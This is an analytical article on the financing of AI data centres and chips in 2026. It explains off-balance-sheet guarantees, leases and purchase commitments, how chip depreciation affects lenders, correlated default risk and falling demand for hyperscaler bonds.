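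Meta's choice of terms gives the critics some support. The arrangement cost Meta more than issuing its own bonds would have, and still left it with most of the risk that the campus would lose value. If Meta had wanted only the freedom to leave, it could in principle have paid a landlord higher rent to take that risk. But few landlords could have taken on a $27 billion campus on those terms, so the guarantee may have been necessary to get the deal done. Meta's motives were probably mixed, and the filings aren't enough to determine how much the accounting mattered.

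Large bond investors weren't fooled. Pimco and others treated Beignet as if it were a Meta subsidiary, and sold some of their Meta bonds after buying Beignet's, Advisor Perspectives reported. People who rely on simple measures of debt are more likely to be misled. Investors commonly judge AI-related borrowing by the balance sheets of the five hyperscalers, which look manageable but are only one part of the financing system, according to Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels*.

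The Federal Reserve's November financial stability report identified about $3 trillion of AI commitments that don't appear as debt on company balance sheets, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. At the seven companies the Fed examined, leases, contracts and guarantees had grown faster than debt. The Fed could add up these commitments because companies had disclosed them. FASB, which sets the accounting standards, would have to change them before companies recorded more of the commitments as liabilities.

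## What the $70 billion counts and what larger estimates count

The Fed's total of about $3 trillion is more than 40 times Bloomberg's $70 billion, although press coverage presented both as companies' off-balance-sheet AI obligations. Both figures can be right because Bloomberg counted only the guarantees in three deals, while most of the Fed's total is future rent and orders for goods and services.

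### The three deals

The newspaper Al Bayan, citing Bloomberg, gives the sizes of the deals as $28 billion for Beignet, $13 billion for Sopaipilla and $29 billion for Big Sky, which add up to $70 billion. These figures match the most that Meta and Broadcom could have to pay, not the amounts that the SPVs agreed to borrow.

| SPV deal | Guarantor | Borrowing | Maximum guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
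| Beignet (Louisiana) | Meta | $27.3 billion | About $28 billion |
| Sopaipilla (El Paso) | Meta | $12.5 billion | About $13 billion |
| Big Sky (chips for Anthropic) | Broadcom | $34.5 billion | $29 billion |
| Total | | $74.3 billion | $70 billion |

Meta guaranteed slightly more than the SPVs borrowed because its guarantee is based on the value of the whole campus, and its partners invested their own money in the ventures as well as the bondholders'. Broadcom guaranteed less than its SPV will borrow, mainly because its guarantee doesn't cover the $4.5 billion of junior notes.

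The $70 billion does not include Nvidia's guarantees, because the three deals already account for the sum. Nvidia signed its $105 billion guarantee for the Ohio campus on 17 August, two days after Bloomberg's story, and its other guarantees came to only $3.5 billion. Al Bayan's report could suggest otherwise, since it described Nvidia as central to these arrangements and ready to guarantee tens of billions of dollars.

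The $70 billion isn't a forecast of losses either, because Meta and Broadcom would pay the full amounts only if the assets were worthless, and the three guarantees are unlikely to fall due together. Under the ordinary terms, Meta can first leave El Paso in 2032 and Louisiana in 2033. By then Anthropic should have repaid most of the Big Sky debt.

### Guarantees that Bloomberg left out

Several other companies had given guarantees by August. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, found $115 billion of guarantees in the filings of the seven companies in the Fed's total, using the period that ended closest to 30 June. Alphabet had the largest share, $51.4 billion, none of which is included in Bloomberg's three deals.

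Most of Alphabet's amount, $43.8 billion, was credit support for data-centre vehicles. That is nearly three times the $15.2 billion of debt on the five Google-backed data centres for Anthropic. Google is probably supporting other sites too, or the maximum it could owe may include more rent than is needed to repay the debt.

Combining these figures with later disclosures gives a rough total for the end of the year.

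| Guarantor | Most it could pay | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $118 billion | All its guarantees in late October |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | Guarantees in mid-2026 |
| Meta | $41 billion | Louisiana and El Paso |
| Broadcom | $29 billion | Big Sky only |
| Oracle | $3.3 billion | Guarantees in mid-2026 |
| Total | About $243 billion | |

This total is about three and a half times Bloomberg's figure, and the Ohio campus alone accounts for more than 40% of it. The total combines figures from different dates, and Alphabet may well have given more guarantees since June.

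It also leaves out a newer deal. *Wall Street's New $63 Billion AI Deal Reveals a Risk* (Duprey, 2026) reports that on 26 October Blackstone and three banks announced a $63 billion financing to buy Broadcom's equipment and rent it to Anthropic. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as in Big Sky, it could owe up to another $53 billion, and the total would be close to $300 billion.

### How leases, purchase contracts and guarantees differ

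A company that orders chips pays when the supplier delivers them. Some of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer has to pay even if it no longer wants the chips. A company that leases a data centre pays rent for years. In both cases the company expects to pay the whole amount and to earn money from what it has bought or rented. A guarantor expects to pay nothing, and any payment it does make mostly covers someone else's loss.

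Suppose a company has ordered $10 billion of chips, signed leases that will cost $10 billion and guaranteed $10 billion of another company's debt. It must pay $20 billion for the chips and leases whatever happens to demand for AI. If demand collapses, the chips and buildings will earn much less, and the company may also have to pay up to $10 billion under the guarantee. Leases and orders are risky too, but the company knows roughly what they will cost.

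A company doesn't owe the price of a server until the server arrives, and by then it has the server too. The Wire's statement that the five hyperscalers owe more money off the books than on them is therefore misleading. Much of the spending now off the books will eventually reach the balance sheet. In Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026), Todd Castagno, who heads accounting research at Morgan Stanley, said investors were asking whether the companies' investments would be paying off by the time the obligations appeared in the accounts.

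Some purchase contracts work much like guarantees, including Nvidia's and Meta's promises to pay for cloud capacity that the providers can't sell to others. Counting these promises as guarantees would add about $51 billion to the $243 billion above.

### What the larger estimates include

Moody's at first counted only leases. It found $969 billion of lease commitments at the end of 2025, including $662 billion for leases that hadn't commenced. By July its figures were $1.2 trillion and more than $820 billion. Ma described the whole $1.2 trillion as off-balance-sheet, but about $380 billion of it was probably for leases already under way, which companies record as liabilities. This assumes that the $820 billion, like the earlier $662 billion, covers only leases that hadn't commenced. The figures fit that assumption, since each is 68% of its total.

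The Japanese newspaper Nikkei published its estimate of $1.65 trillion on 21 July, using the accounts of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (Yamada, 2026, *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*). The total included contracts for chips and servers as well as leases, and had grown eightfold in four years.

Meta's share helps to show what Nikkei counted. Tom's Hardware put it at $420 billion. At the end of March, Meta had $182.88 billion of leases that hadn't commenced and $237.67 billion of non-cancelable purchase commitments:

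$182.88 billion + $237.67 billion = $420.55 billion

The match is too close to be a coincidence. Nikkei evidently left out Meta's $28 billion guarantee for Louisiana, so its $1.65 trillion of "hidden debts" probably includes little or none of Bloomberg's $70 billion.

Nikkei also reported that the hidden amount was larger than the $1.35 trillion of debt on the five companies' balance sheets. This comparison depends heavily on the definition of debt. Lichtenberg reported that Michael Barr, a Fed governor, expected the recorded debt of seven companies, including all five of Nikkei's, to pass $800 billion by the end of 2026. Nikkei must therefore have used a broader definition, perhaps one that includes leases and other liabilities.

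The Wall Street Journal counted about $3 trillion in commitments by nine companies in mid-August. According to FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet*, it used the footnotes of the companies' latest filings and described the commitments as mostly related to AI. MacroMicro lists the nine as the five hyperscalers plus Nvidia, Broadcom, the chipmaker AMD and SpaceX. The four largest cloud companies accounted for $2.4 trillion of that, in equipment orders and leases that hadn't taken effect.

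That is $750 billion more than Nikkei had found at five companies less than a month earlier. Four of those five companies hadn't yet reported second-quarter results when Nikkei's article appeared, and the new filings probably explain much of the increase. The Journal may also have counted contracts that Nikkei left out.

| Who counted | Total | Companies | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, August | $70 billion | Meta and Broadcom | Guarantees in three deals |
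| Moody's, for the end of 2025 | $969 billion | Hyperscalers | Leases, including $662 billion not commenced |
| Moody's, July | $1.2 trillion | Hyperscalers | Leases, including over $820 billion for data centres under construction |
| Nikkei, July | $1.65 trillion | Five hyperscalers | Leases not commenced and purchase contracts |
| Wall Street Journal, August | About $3 trillion | Nine | Off-balance-sheet commitments in filings |
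| Moody's, September | $2.8 trillion | Five hyperscalers | Leases, purchase contracts and guarantees |
| Federal Reserve, November | Over $3 trillion | Seven | Leases not commenced, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, to June |

The three largest totals agree fairly well. The Fed reported more than $1 trillion of leases and more than $2 trillion of contracts and guarantees. Cape Fear calculated $3.18 trillion from the companies' filings: $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase contracts and the $115 billion of guarantees. Nvidia accounts for roughly $300 billion of this and Broadcom for perhaps $160 billion. Without them the total is about $2.7 trillion, close to what Moody's found for the five hyperscalers.

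Guarantees are therefore less than 4% of the filing-based total, or about 7% with Nvidia's Ohio guarantee included. Three items are much larger than any guarantee: Microsoft's $329.1 billion of leases that haven't started, Nvidia's $279 billion of orders for supplies and capacity, and Alphabet's $707 billion of contracts for supplies, energy and content. Not all of the $3 trillion is AI spending, since Alphabet buys content for businesses such as YouTube.

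### Where adding the totals counts the same obligation twice

The large estimates overlap almost completely. The same Microsoft lease can appear in the figures from Moody's, Nikkei, the Journal and the Fed, so adding them together could count it more than once.

Adding these commitments to the debt of other borrowers can count the same money twice. Suppose a developer borrows $8 billion to build a data centre and a hyperscaler agrees to pay $15 billion of rent for it. The two obligations add up to $23 billion, but the developer will use part of the rent to repay its lenders, so the hyperscaler's customers only have to generate $15 billion to cover both. The Fed estimates that public debt tied to advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion. Adding that to its $3 trillion figure would double-count money wherever a developer has borrowed against one of the leases.

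Bloomberg's figure overlaps with Bank of America's $309 billion in the same way. The bank's tally probably includes large bond sales by SPVs, such as Sopaipilla's $12.5 billion sale. Meta's guarantee protects the Sopaipilla bonds. If Meta has to pay, its money replaces what the bondholders would otherwise have got from the campus.

OpenAI owes the rent at the Ohio campus, and Nvidia has guaranteed part of it. Counting both the rent and the guarantee would count the guaranteed part twice, because only one of the two companies would pay it in any given month. The Fed's total avoids this overlap because OpenAI isn't one of its seven companies, but a count that included AI laboratories would have to leave out either the guarantee or the rent it covers.

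Meta's Louisiana campus is harder to classify. An estimate can reasonably include both the guarantee and the first four years of rent, because Meta could owe both. Adding 20 years of rent to the full $28 billion guarantee would overstate what Meta could owe, because Meta pays the later rent only if it stays, and the guaranteed value falls over time.

The Fed's total also includes some double counting, because it covers both a cloud company's order for Nvidia equipment and Nvidia's order for the parts. If the cloud company orders $100 million of equipment and Nvidia needs $25 million of parts to make it, the total rises by $125 million, although the customer's $100 million will pay for the parts too. The $125 million overstates spending on AI, but it is more defensible as a measure of risk, since Nvidia would still owe its suppliers if the customer failed to pay.

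### What discounting does to a long lease

The Fed warned that its figures are undiscounted and "not directly comparable" with recorded debt. A dollar of rent due in 2045 counts as a full dollar, even though a company could cover it by setting aside much less today and letting it earn interest.

Consider a 20-year lease at $1 billion a year that starts three years from now, with rent due at the end of each year. The payments add up to $20 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, their value today is:

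1/1.05⁴ + 1/1.05⁵ + … + 1/1.05²³ ≈ $10.8 billion

An order for $20 billion of chips that arrive in a year is worth $19 billion today on the same basis. Discounting reduces the value of long leases far more than the value of orders. If every lease in Cape Fear's total followed the pattern in this example, the $1.14 trillion would be worth about $610 billion. The true reduction is probably smaller, because some leases are much shorter.

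Recorded debt leaves out most future interest. A company that sells $10 billion of 20-year bonds at 5% will pay $10 billion in interest and repay the $10 billion it borrowed, but it records only $10 billion of debt. Without discounting, the lease described above would appear twice as large as this debt, although the two cost the company about the same in today's money. The claim that commitments are three times recorded debt therefore exaggerates the difference.

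### What changed after June

Companies kept signing contracts in the third quarter. Meta's non-cancelable commitments grew by $217 billion between its first-quarter and third-quarter filings, about three times Bloomberg's $70 billion. The full increase can't be added to the Fed's total, because Meta had already signed some of these contracts by June. Nvidia's guarantees rose from $3.5 billion at the end of July to $118 billion in late October, mostly because of the Ohio campus.

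The Fed's November total stops at the end of June and will be badly out of date until the next report comes out in the spring. The published breakdown doesn't show whether the staff included the Ohio guarantee.

Nvidia's $500 billion plan had added little by late November, when the headline amount hadn't turned into completed deals, according to IEEE Techblog's *Will Nvidia’s Retreat from Circular Financing Deals Curtail the AI CAPEX Infrastructure*. A possible exception is a chip lease of up to $51.3 billion for SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, found that four of Nvidia's six partners were in the group financing the lease, though the filings don't make clear whether it is part of the plan. SpaceX backs the lease with its own credit and puts in 15% of the money first, so the deal belongs with the leases in these totals. SpaceX is among the Journal's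 nine companies but not the Fed's seven.

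## When the guarantees would cost money, and how much

A tenant's default is enough to trigger Google's and Nvidia's rent guarantees. Meta and Broadcom lose money on their guarantees only if two things go wrong. Alphabet's support for data-centre vehicles and Nvidia's Ohio guarantee make up about 60% of the roughly $243 billion of guarantees at the end of the year.

| Arrangement | What has to happen | What else has to go wrong |
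|---|---|---|
| Meta's two campuses | Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it | A building is worth less than its guaranteed value |
| Big Sky (Broadcom) | Anthropic stops paying | The racks sell for less than the protected debt |
| Data centres for Anthropic (Google) | Fluidstack stops paying rent | Nothing, though Google can take over the lease |
| Ohio campus (Nvidia) | OpenAI's affiliate defaults | Nothing |
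| Nvidia's promises to buy cloud capacity | A cloud company can't find enough customers | The capacity is worth less to Nvidia than the agreed price |
| Nvidia's plan with six firms | Probably a customer's default | The chips are worth less than the contract requires |

### What a default costs on a chip loan

Lenders usually advance 70% to 80% of the value of the chips, according to *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity* (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026). They also want the project's income to be at least 1.3 times the interest and principal due in each period. In a hypothetical loan on similar terms, an SPV buys chips for 100, borrows 80 and repays 16 of principal a year for five years. If the tenant defaults after two years, the SPV still owes 48.

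If the chips lose 35% of their value each year, they fetch:

100 × 0.65² = 42.25

The shortfall is 5.75. If the chips lose 50% of their value a year, they sell for 25 and the shortfall is 23. The lenders lose nothing if the chips lose less than about 31% a year. These figures leave out unpaid interest and the cost of selling the chips.

| Default after | Debt left | Shortfall at 25% a year | Shortfall at 35% a year | Shortfall at 50% a year |
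|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 64 | None | None | 14 |
| Two years | 48 | None | 5.75 | 23 |
| Three years | 32 | None | 4.5 | 19.5 |
| Four years | 16 | None | None | 9.75 |

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what Broadcom might pay on Big Sky. Suppose the $34.5 billion of debt paid for all the racks, the racks are all two years old, and Anthropic has repaid 40% of the protected debt, leaving $18 billion. If the racks had lost 35% of their value each year, they would sell for $14.6 billion and Broadcom would pay $3.4 billion. If they had lost 50% each year, they would sell for $8.6 billion and Broadcom would pay $9.4 billion. Both payments are far below Broadcom's $29 billion maximum.

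### How long AI chips keep their value

Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it. Most cloud providers assume about six years, though Amazon cut its estimate from six to five, according to the brokerage Futu. Lenders have been more cautious and typically want full repayment within three to five years, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

Michael Burry, an investor best known for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in 2025 that the companies inflate their profits by assuming their chips will last much too long. A company that spends $60 billion on chips deducts $10 billion a year from profit if it assumes they will last six years, but $20 billion if it assumes three. The Next Web's *Making AI chips an asset class looks like a market top* (2026) reports that Burry has also bet against AI companies' shares, arguing that today's chips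 will be obsolete before the companies earn back what they spent.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang answered this kind of argument by citing the A100, a chip the company launched in 2020. Customers still use it commercially, and he said some contracts could extend its economic life to ten years, according to Webull's *'Bond King' Jeff Gundlach Compares Nvidia's $500 Billion AI Financing Push*. This is decent evidence against a three-year life but weaker evidence about resale value, because a company may keep using an old chip that would sell for very little.

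Rents are more informative, and in 2026 they mostly supported Huang. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). That was about half the rent of the much newer B200. Companies that couldn't get enough new chips seem to have rented old ones instead.

Rental prices are poorly measured, however. In mid-October an index of actual H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A lender who used the advertised price would have estimated the chip's income at almost 30% more than one who used the index.

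The best case for long chip lives comes from *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (Ornn Data, 2026). Ornn runs a platform for trading computing power and supplied the September price for the H100. It found that customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer in September, up from 74% in March. Rents rose 20% over the same period, even though the number of A100s on offer grew 13%.

Older chips can also be cheap to run for some jobs. Ornn calculated the cost of generating a million tokens (words or parts of words) with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. On fully used rented hardware, it was $0.12 on the older A100 and $0.27 on the newer H100. The tests used different set-ups, and Ornn didn't establish that demand for such jobs had caused the rise in A100 rents.

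Ornn also publishes estimates of rents on contracts of up to five years. These estimates imply an average rent for the fourth and fifth years, which gives a rough annual decline.

| Nvidia chip | Announced | Rent in years four and five, compared with now | Approximate fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 74% | 7% |
| H100 | 2022 | 47% | 17% |
| H200 | 2023 | 33% | 24% |
| B200 | 2024 | 31% | 25% |
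| B300 | 2025 | 43% | 19% |

Nobody has to trade at these prices, because Ornn's analysts estimate them. Still, they are a long way from a collapse.

A chip's resale value falls faster than its rent, because each year the buyer gets one year less of use. Suppose a chip lasts six years and its rent falls 25% a year. Ignoring interest and running costs, the share of its lifetime rent still to come after two years is:

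(0.75² + 0.75³ + 0.75⁴ + 0.75⁵) ÷ (1 + 0.75 + … + 0.75⁵) ≈ 47%

A buyer would then pay about 47 for a chip that cost 100, almost enough to cover the 48 owed on the hypothetical loan. Extending the chip's life to ten years raises the price only to about 54, because the later years bring in so little rent. How fast rents fall therefore matters more to a lender than whether the chip still works in year ten.

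All of these rents reflect a shortage that might well be over by the time a guarantor had to pay. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at the University of Chicago's business school, warned in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that if several AI laboratories defaulted together, lenders could try to sell many used chips at once and push prices down.

Lenders also have no good record of resale prices to consult. Nishball and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells its own price index to lenders, pointed out that companies negotiate most rentals privately and that there is no active futures market to provide a reference price. Lenders' estimates of how much of its value a chip keeps after three years range from 10% to 60%, according to The Unicus Investor, a sceptical newsletter. The invented loan still has 32 outstanding at that point, so a sale would bring in 22 less than lenders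 are owed at the low estimate and 28 more at the high one.

Broadcom's position is even harder to judge, because nearly all of this evidence is about Nvidia's chips. Big Sky's racks contain TPUs, which fewer companies use. A strong market for old A100s is only indirect evidence of what a used TPU would sell for.

Jeffrey Gundlach, who runs the bond manager DoubleLine, objected to Nvidia's $500 billion plan because it would use "assets of unknown life as collateral for long term debt". He compared it to selling 30-year securities backed by warehouses of bananas. The comparison does not fit existing chip loans, since Big Sky's debt lasts only five years.

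This criticism applies better to where the market may be going. The heads of KKR, one of Nvidia's partners, said computing needed "long-duration capital", and Huang argued that software updates keep extending the chips' useful life. If lenders accepted this and extended the hypothetical loan to ten years, the SPV would still owe 64 after two years. If the chips lost 35% of their value each year, the shortfall would rise from 5.75 to 21.75.

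### Why buildings are safer than chips

A data centre's next tenant can replace the chips and keep the building, the land and the power connection. Building a new data centre has also become more expensive. Quartz reported that the expected cost of one in Michigan rose from $10 billion to about $16 billion in less than a year. Anyone who needs a data centre quickly will therefore probably pay more for an existing one. In July, Nishball and colleagues found that smaller cloud companies had trouble getting data-centre space, even with Nvidia's backing.

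But few companies could fill a campus the size of Hyperion, and if demand for computing collapsed, they would have little reason to move to rural Louisiana. New chips may also need different cooling or wiring. The power connection would keep more of its value if other industries wanted the electricity there.

Meta's possible loss can be estimated the same way as Broadcom's. On the simple repayment schedule used earlier for Hyperion's bonds, Beignet would still owe about $24 billion in 2033, when Meta can first leave. If Michael Cembalest is right that the guaranteed value always exceeds the debt, Meta has guaranteed at least that much. Meta would then owe at least $5 billion if the campus were worth 70% of the roughly $27 billion it will have cost, and nearly $11 billion if it were worth half.

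Meta also decides whether to leave, whereas a chipmaker can't choose whether its customer defaults. If leaving meant a bill of $11 billion, Meta might prefer to stay even with more computing capacity than it wanted. Four more years of rent would cost about $12 billion at the current rate, but Meta would keep the use of the buildings and face a smaller guarantee in 2037.

### Why the losses would come together

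CreditSights compared giving one of these guarantees to "writing a put". A put is a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at an agreed price, however far the market price has fallen. The writer sells the contract for a fee and bears the loss if the asset's price falls below the agreed price. After a default, a chip guarantor is in much the same position, with the remaining debt as the agreed price.

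The fee usually isn't visible, because the chipmaker earns it by selling more chips. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Nvidia's support for resale values "in a certain sense, a price cut", as Webull reported.

Nvidia collects an explicit fee when it promises to buy capacity from smaller cloud companies. Nishball and colleagues give the example of a chip that rents for $6.75 an hour in its first year, when Nvidia has promised to pay $3.68 an hour if nobody else will. Nvidia takes 40% of the rent above its promised price, or about $1.23 an hour. If the market rent fell to $2, Nvidia might have to pay the promised $3.68 and lose $1.68 an hour.

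CreditSights also called the guarantees pro-cyclical, meaning they help the industry grow in good times and add to its troubles in bad ones. If demand for AI weakened, tenants would struggle to pay just as used chips lost value and the chipmaker sold fewer new ones.

The effect on the cost of a guarantee can be large. Suppose the tenant in the invented loan has a 5% chance of defaulting after two years, and there is a 20% chance of a slump. In a slump, the chips lose 50% of their value a year and a default costs the guarantor 23. Without one, they lose 25% a year and are still worth enough to cover the debt.

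| | Chance of a default in a slump | Average cost to the guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults have nothing to do with the slump | 5% × 20% = 1% | 0.23 |
| The tenant defaults only in a slump | 5% | 1.15 |

Neither a default by the tenant nor a slump is more likely in the second case. The guarantee costs five times as much only because the two happen together. A guarantor that assessed the tenant and the chips separately would badly underestimate the risk.

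Nvidia's Ohio guarantee has this problem on a huge scale. *The Guarantor of Last Resort* (Sridharan and Raghavendra) reports that Nvidia expects each generation of hardware at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue, and AI laboratories to supply about a quarter of its business next year. If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia would have to pay under the guarantee and would probably lose much of that revenue too. *NVIDIA, the Circle at Rest* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that Nvidia doesn't control whether OpenAI gets the credit rating that would end the guarantee early, so Nvidia stays exposed for longest if OpenAI remains a weak borrower.

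Brian Gelfand of TCW was worried about this kind of rare but severe loss when he commented on the guarantees in August. Huang answered credit investors by pointing to the 25% limit and to the six partners' own checks on each project, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia calms its own credit market*. But the limit applies only to Nvidia's plan with those partners, and a good project that passes careful lenders' checks can still be hurt by an industry-wide slump.

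The BIS warned of a related danger, that the SPVs could have trouble refinancing or that private lenders could pull back, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). An SPV that could otherwise have borrowed to get through a bad year might then have to call on its guarantor.

Hepp estimated that a severe slump, taking $10 trillion to $14 trillion off the value of AI-linked shares, would cause total credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion. That is about 6% to 13% of the financing he identified, which adds up to a little over $1 trillion. He presents the slump as an illustration, not a forecast, and some of his inputs are his own estimates, including $200 billion for private credit.

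### Whether the guarantors could pay

Broadcom could cover the $9.4 billion loss in the rough Big Sky calculation with one quarter's cash flow. But if it also guaranteed most of the $63 billion financing announced in October, in the same proportion as Big Sky, the most it could owe would rise to about $82 billion, or roughly two years of cash flow at the early 2026 rate. Anthropic is the tenant in both deals, so a default by Anthropic could trigger both guarantees.

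Chicago Booth's Hepp compared Broadcom with the bond insurers that failed investors in 2008, because its guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. He is right about the timing, but those insurers had little besides their insurance business to draw on. Broadcom sells chips and software to many other customers, so a slump would reduce its profits but not necessarily wipe them out.

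Nvidia has much more money. It reported an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter to 25 October and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. Suspending payments to shareholders would free enough cash to cover its $118 billion of guarantees in just over a year. Nvidia would probably have longer than that to find the cash, because the Ohio guarantee builds up in phases.

Nvidia's orders for parts and manufacturing capacity are a bigger strain. They had risen to $390 billion by November, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia would normally recover that money by selling chips. If a slump made a fifth of the orders worthless, Nvidia would lose $78 billion, two-thirds of the most it could owe on all its guarantees.

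A guarantor's credit can also weaken for reasons that have nothing to do with AI demand. After Huang left and then returned as Nvidia's chief executive, S&P warned on 25 November that it would very probably lower the company's AA rating, according to trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). S&P cited risks in how the company is run, and expected to lower the rating by only one notch unless investigations or new revelations did further harm. A one-notch cut would give Nvidia the same rating as Meta, so its guarantees would still be worth a great deal to lenders.

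Meta could pay the $41 billion maximum on its guarantees with less than two quarters of operating profit at its early 2026 rate, and it should have until 2032 to prepare. Quartz wrote that investors who lend to hyperscalers rely much more on the companies' existing businesses and the wording of their leases than on the buildings. Meta's purchase commitments would test its finances more, since they are about eleven times as large as its guarantees.

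All three companies could very likely survive one large default. In a general slump they would probably still pay, but they might have to cut investment and share buybacks, and borrow when lenders were nervous.

### Whether the tenants can pay

Anthropic is the most important tenant because Big Sky, the October financing and Google's five guaranteed sites all depend on its rent. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's account of its 2 November securities filing. That loss was only about 3% of revenue. The net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but it was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes and is a poor measure of Anthropic's ability to pay rent.

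Big Sky looks affordable on these figures. The estimated rent of $8.2 billion a year is about 12% of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The company also needs the chips to serve its customers, so it would have a strong reason to keep paying for them even if it fell behind on other bills. It would be most likely to give them up if it had more than its customers needed, and other companies might then have too many as well.

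It is less clear whether Anthropic can afford everything else it has ordered. The filing listed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, or 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Spread evenly over ten years, the payments would come to about $22 billion a quarter. Revenue would have to grow by about a third just to match them, with nothing left for salaries or anything else.

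Growth on that scale is possible, because revenue rose 47% in the third quarter alone. But growth slowed from 144% the quarter before, and Anthropic couldn't meet these commitments for long if revenue stayed at $17 billion a quarter. Lenders are counting on a company that roughly breaks even today to become several times larger.

Smaller cloud companies have less room for error. CoreWeave, one of the largest of them, owed $24.9 billion and spent 26% of its revenue on interest, according to The Unicus Investor. Jim Chanos, an investor who bets against companies he considers overvalued, argued that many of these businesses lose money even under generous assumptions about how long chips last, Futu reported.

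Nvidia's promises to buy capacity would help such companies pay their lenders, but not their shareholders. In Nishball and colleagues' example, Nvidia promises to pay an average of $2.36 an hour over six years, while a customer signing a six-year contract would pay about $4. Long-term rents would have to fall by about 40% before the cloud company would benefit from using the promise. It would then make roughly no return on its investment but could still cover its debt payments.

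## What price bond investors asked for AI debt

Bond investors charged Amazon and Alphabet more to borrow as 2026 went on, though few expected either company to default. The companies may have issued more bonds than investors wanted, or investors may have begun to doubt that AI would earn enough to repay the debt. The prices of new bonds, old bonds and default insurance give some evidence about which explanation is right.

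### How a company sells a large bond in a day

A company like Amazon can sell $25 billion of bonds within a day. It hires several banks to run the sale and splits the bonds into parts with different maturities, so that different kinds of investor can take part. A typical sale goes like this:

1. In the morning, the banks announce the sale and suggest a spread over Treasuries for each part. This first guidance is deliberately generous.
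2. Investors place orders, and the banks let the market know how large the total has become.
3. If there are plenty of orders, the banks lower the spread, which traders call tightening.
4. Some investors cut or withdraw their orders because they don't want the bonds at the lower spread.
5. The company settles the amount and the final spread, and the banks divide the bonds among the remaining buyers.

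When Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds in August, the guidance for the longest-dated bond was 1.55 percentage points over Treasuries and the final spread was 1.3 points, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet borrowed $25bn for AI. Even it had to pay up* (2026). The 0.25-point drop saved Alphabet $2.5 million a year in interest on each $1 billion of that bond.

Investors judge a bond sale by two measures. The cover ratio is the value of orders divided by the amount sold, so $75 billion of orders for $25 billion of bonds gives a ratio of three. The new-issue concession is the extra yield a new bond offers over the company's similar existing bonds. If a company has a 30-year bond trading at 110 basis points over Treasuries and sells a new one at 125, the concession is 15 basis points.

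Small concessions can add up. Once investors can buy the new bond at a spread of 125 basis points, they have no reason to accept 110 on the old one, so the old bond's price tends to fall until the two spreads are similar. The next sale then starts from the higher spread. Five sales with concessions of 10 basis points each could raise a company's spread by 50 basis points if nothing lowers it in between.

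The cover ratio is a less reliable measure. A fund that wants $50 million of a popular bond may order $200 million because it expects to receive only a quarter of its order. When demand weakens, funds stop padding their orders, and the ratio falls more than real demand does. The ratio also depends on when it is measured, since orders usually peak before the final cut in the spread.

### How demand changed between February and August

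Hyperscalers had little trouble finding buyers early in the year. In February, investors ordered nearly five times as many of their bonds as were on offer, according to *Cover ratios for hyperscaler bonds declining* (2026), a note by Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok. But hyperscalers still paid a little more than other companies to sell new bonds. From data to late May, Gillum (2026), in *AI's New Frontier*, put their average concession, the extra yield on a new bond over the issuer's existing ones, at around 12 basis points, compared with about 2.5 for the investment-grade market. On a $25 billion sale, that difference costs about $24 million a year.

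AI companies were also selling bonds very quickly. Bloomberg's *$300 Billion AI Debt Binge Spreads From Wall Street to Tokyo* (2026) reported that in May, Alphabet's bankers were still finishing $17 billion of bond sales when word spread that the company was offering more, this time in yen.

Investors resisted more openly in July, when Amazon made a surprise sale of $25 billion in bonds. Ma (2026) reports in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* that Amazon had to offer 18 to 21 basis points of extra yield on its longest bonds, and that orders were 2.5 times the bonds on offer, down from 3.2 times at its previous dollar sale in March.

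That comparison understates the fall because it sets July's peak orders against March's final orders. GlobalCapital's *The hyperscaler hype could be fading* reported that orders for the July bonds peaked at $62 billion, which gives the ratio of 2.5, but dropped to almost $41 billion after the banks tightened the spread. Amazon's final cover ratio therefore halved in four months, from 3.2 to 1.6.

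| Sale | Amount sold | Peak orders | Final orders | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, March | $37 billion | Not reported | About $119 billion | 3.2 at the end |
| Amazon, July | $25 billion | $62 billion | Almost $41 billion | 2.5 at the peak, 1.6 at the end |
| Alphabet, August | $25 billion | About $115 billion | Not reported | 4.6 at the peak |

One investor told GlobalCapital that buyers felt less urgency to buy as hyperscalers sold more bonds. Another said buyers were increasingly willing to wait for cheaper bonds, since the same companies were bound to return with more.

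Slok's figures show the same decline, to below two in July. Over the same months, the ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point, Ma reported, so investors hadn't lost interest in corporate bonds generally. But hyperscalers rarely hold many bond sales in one month, and Amazon's probably accounts for much of July's low figure.

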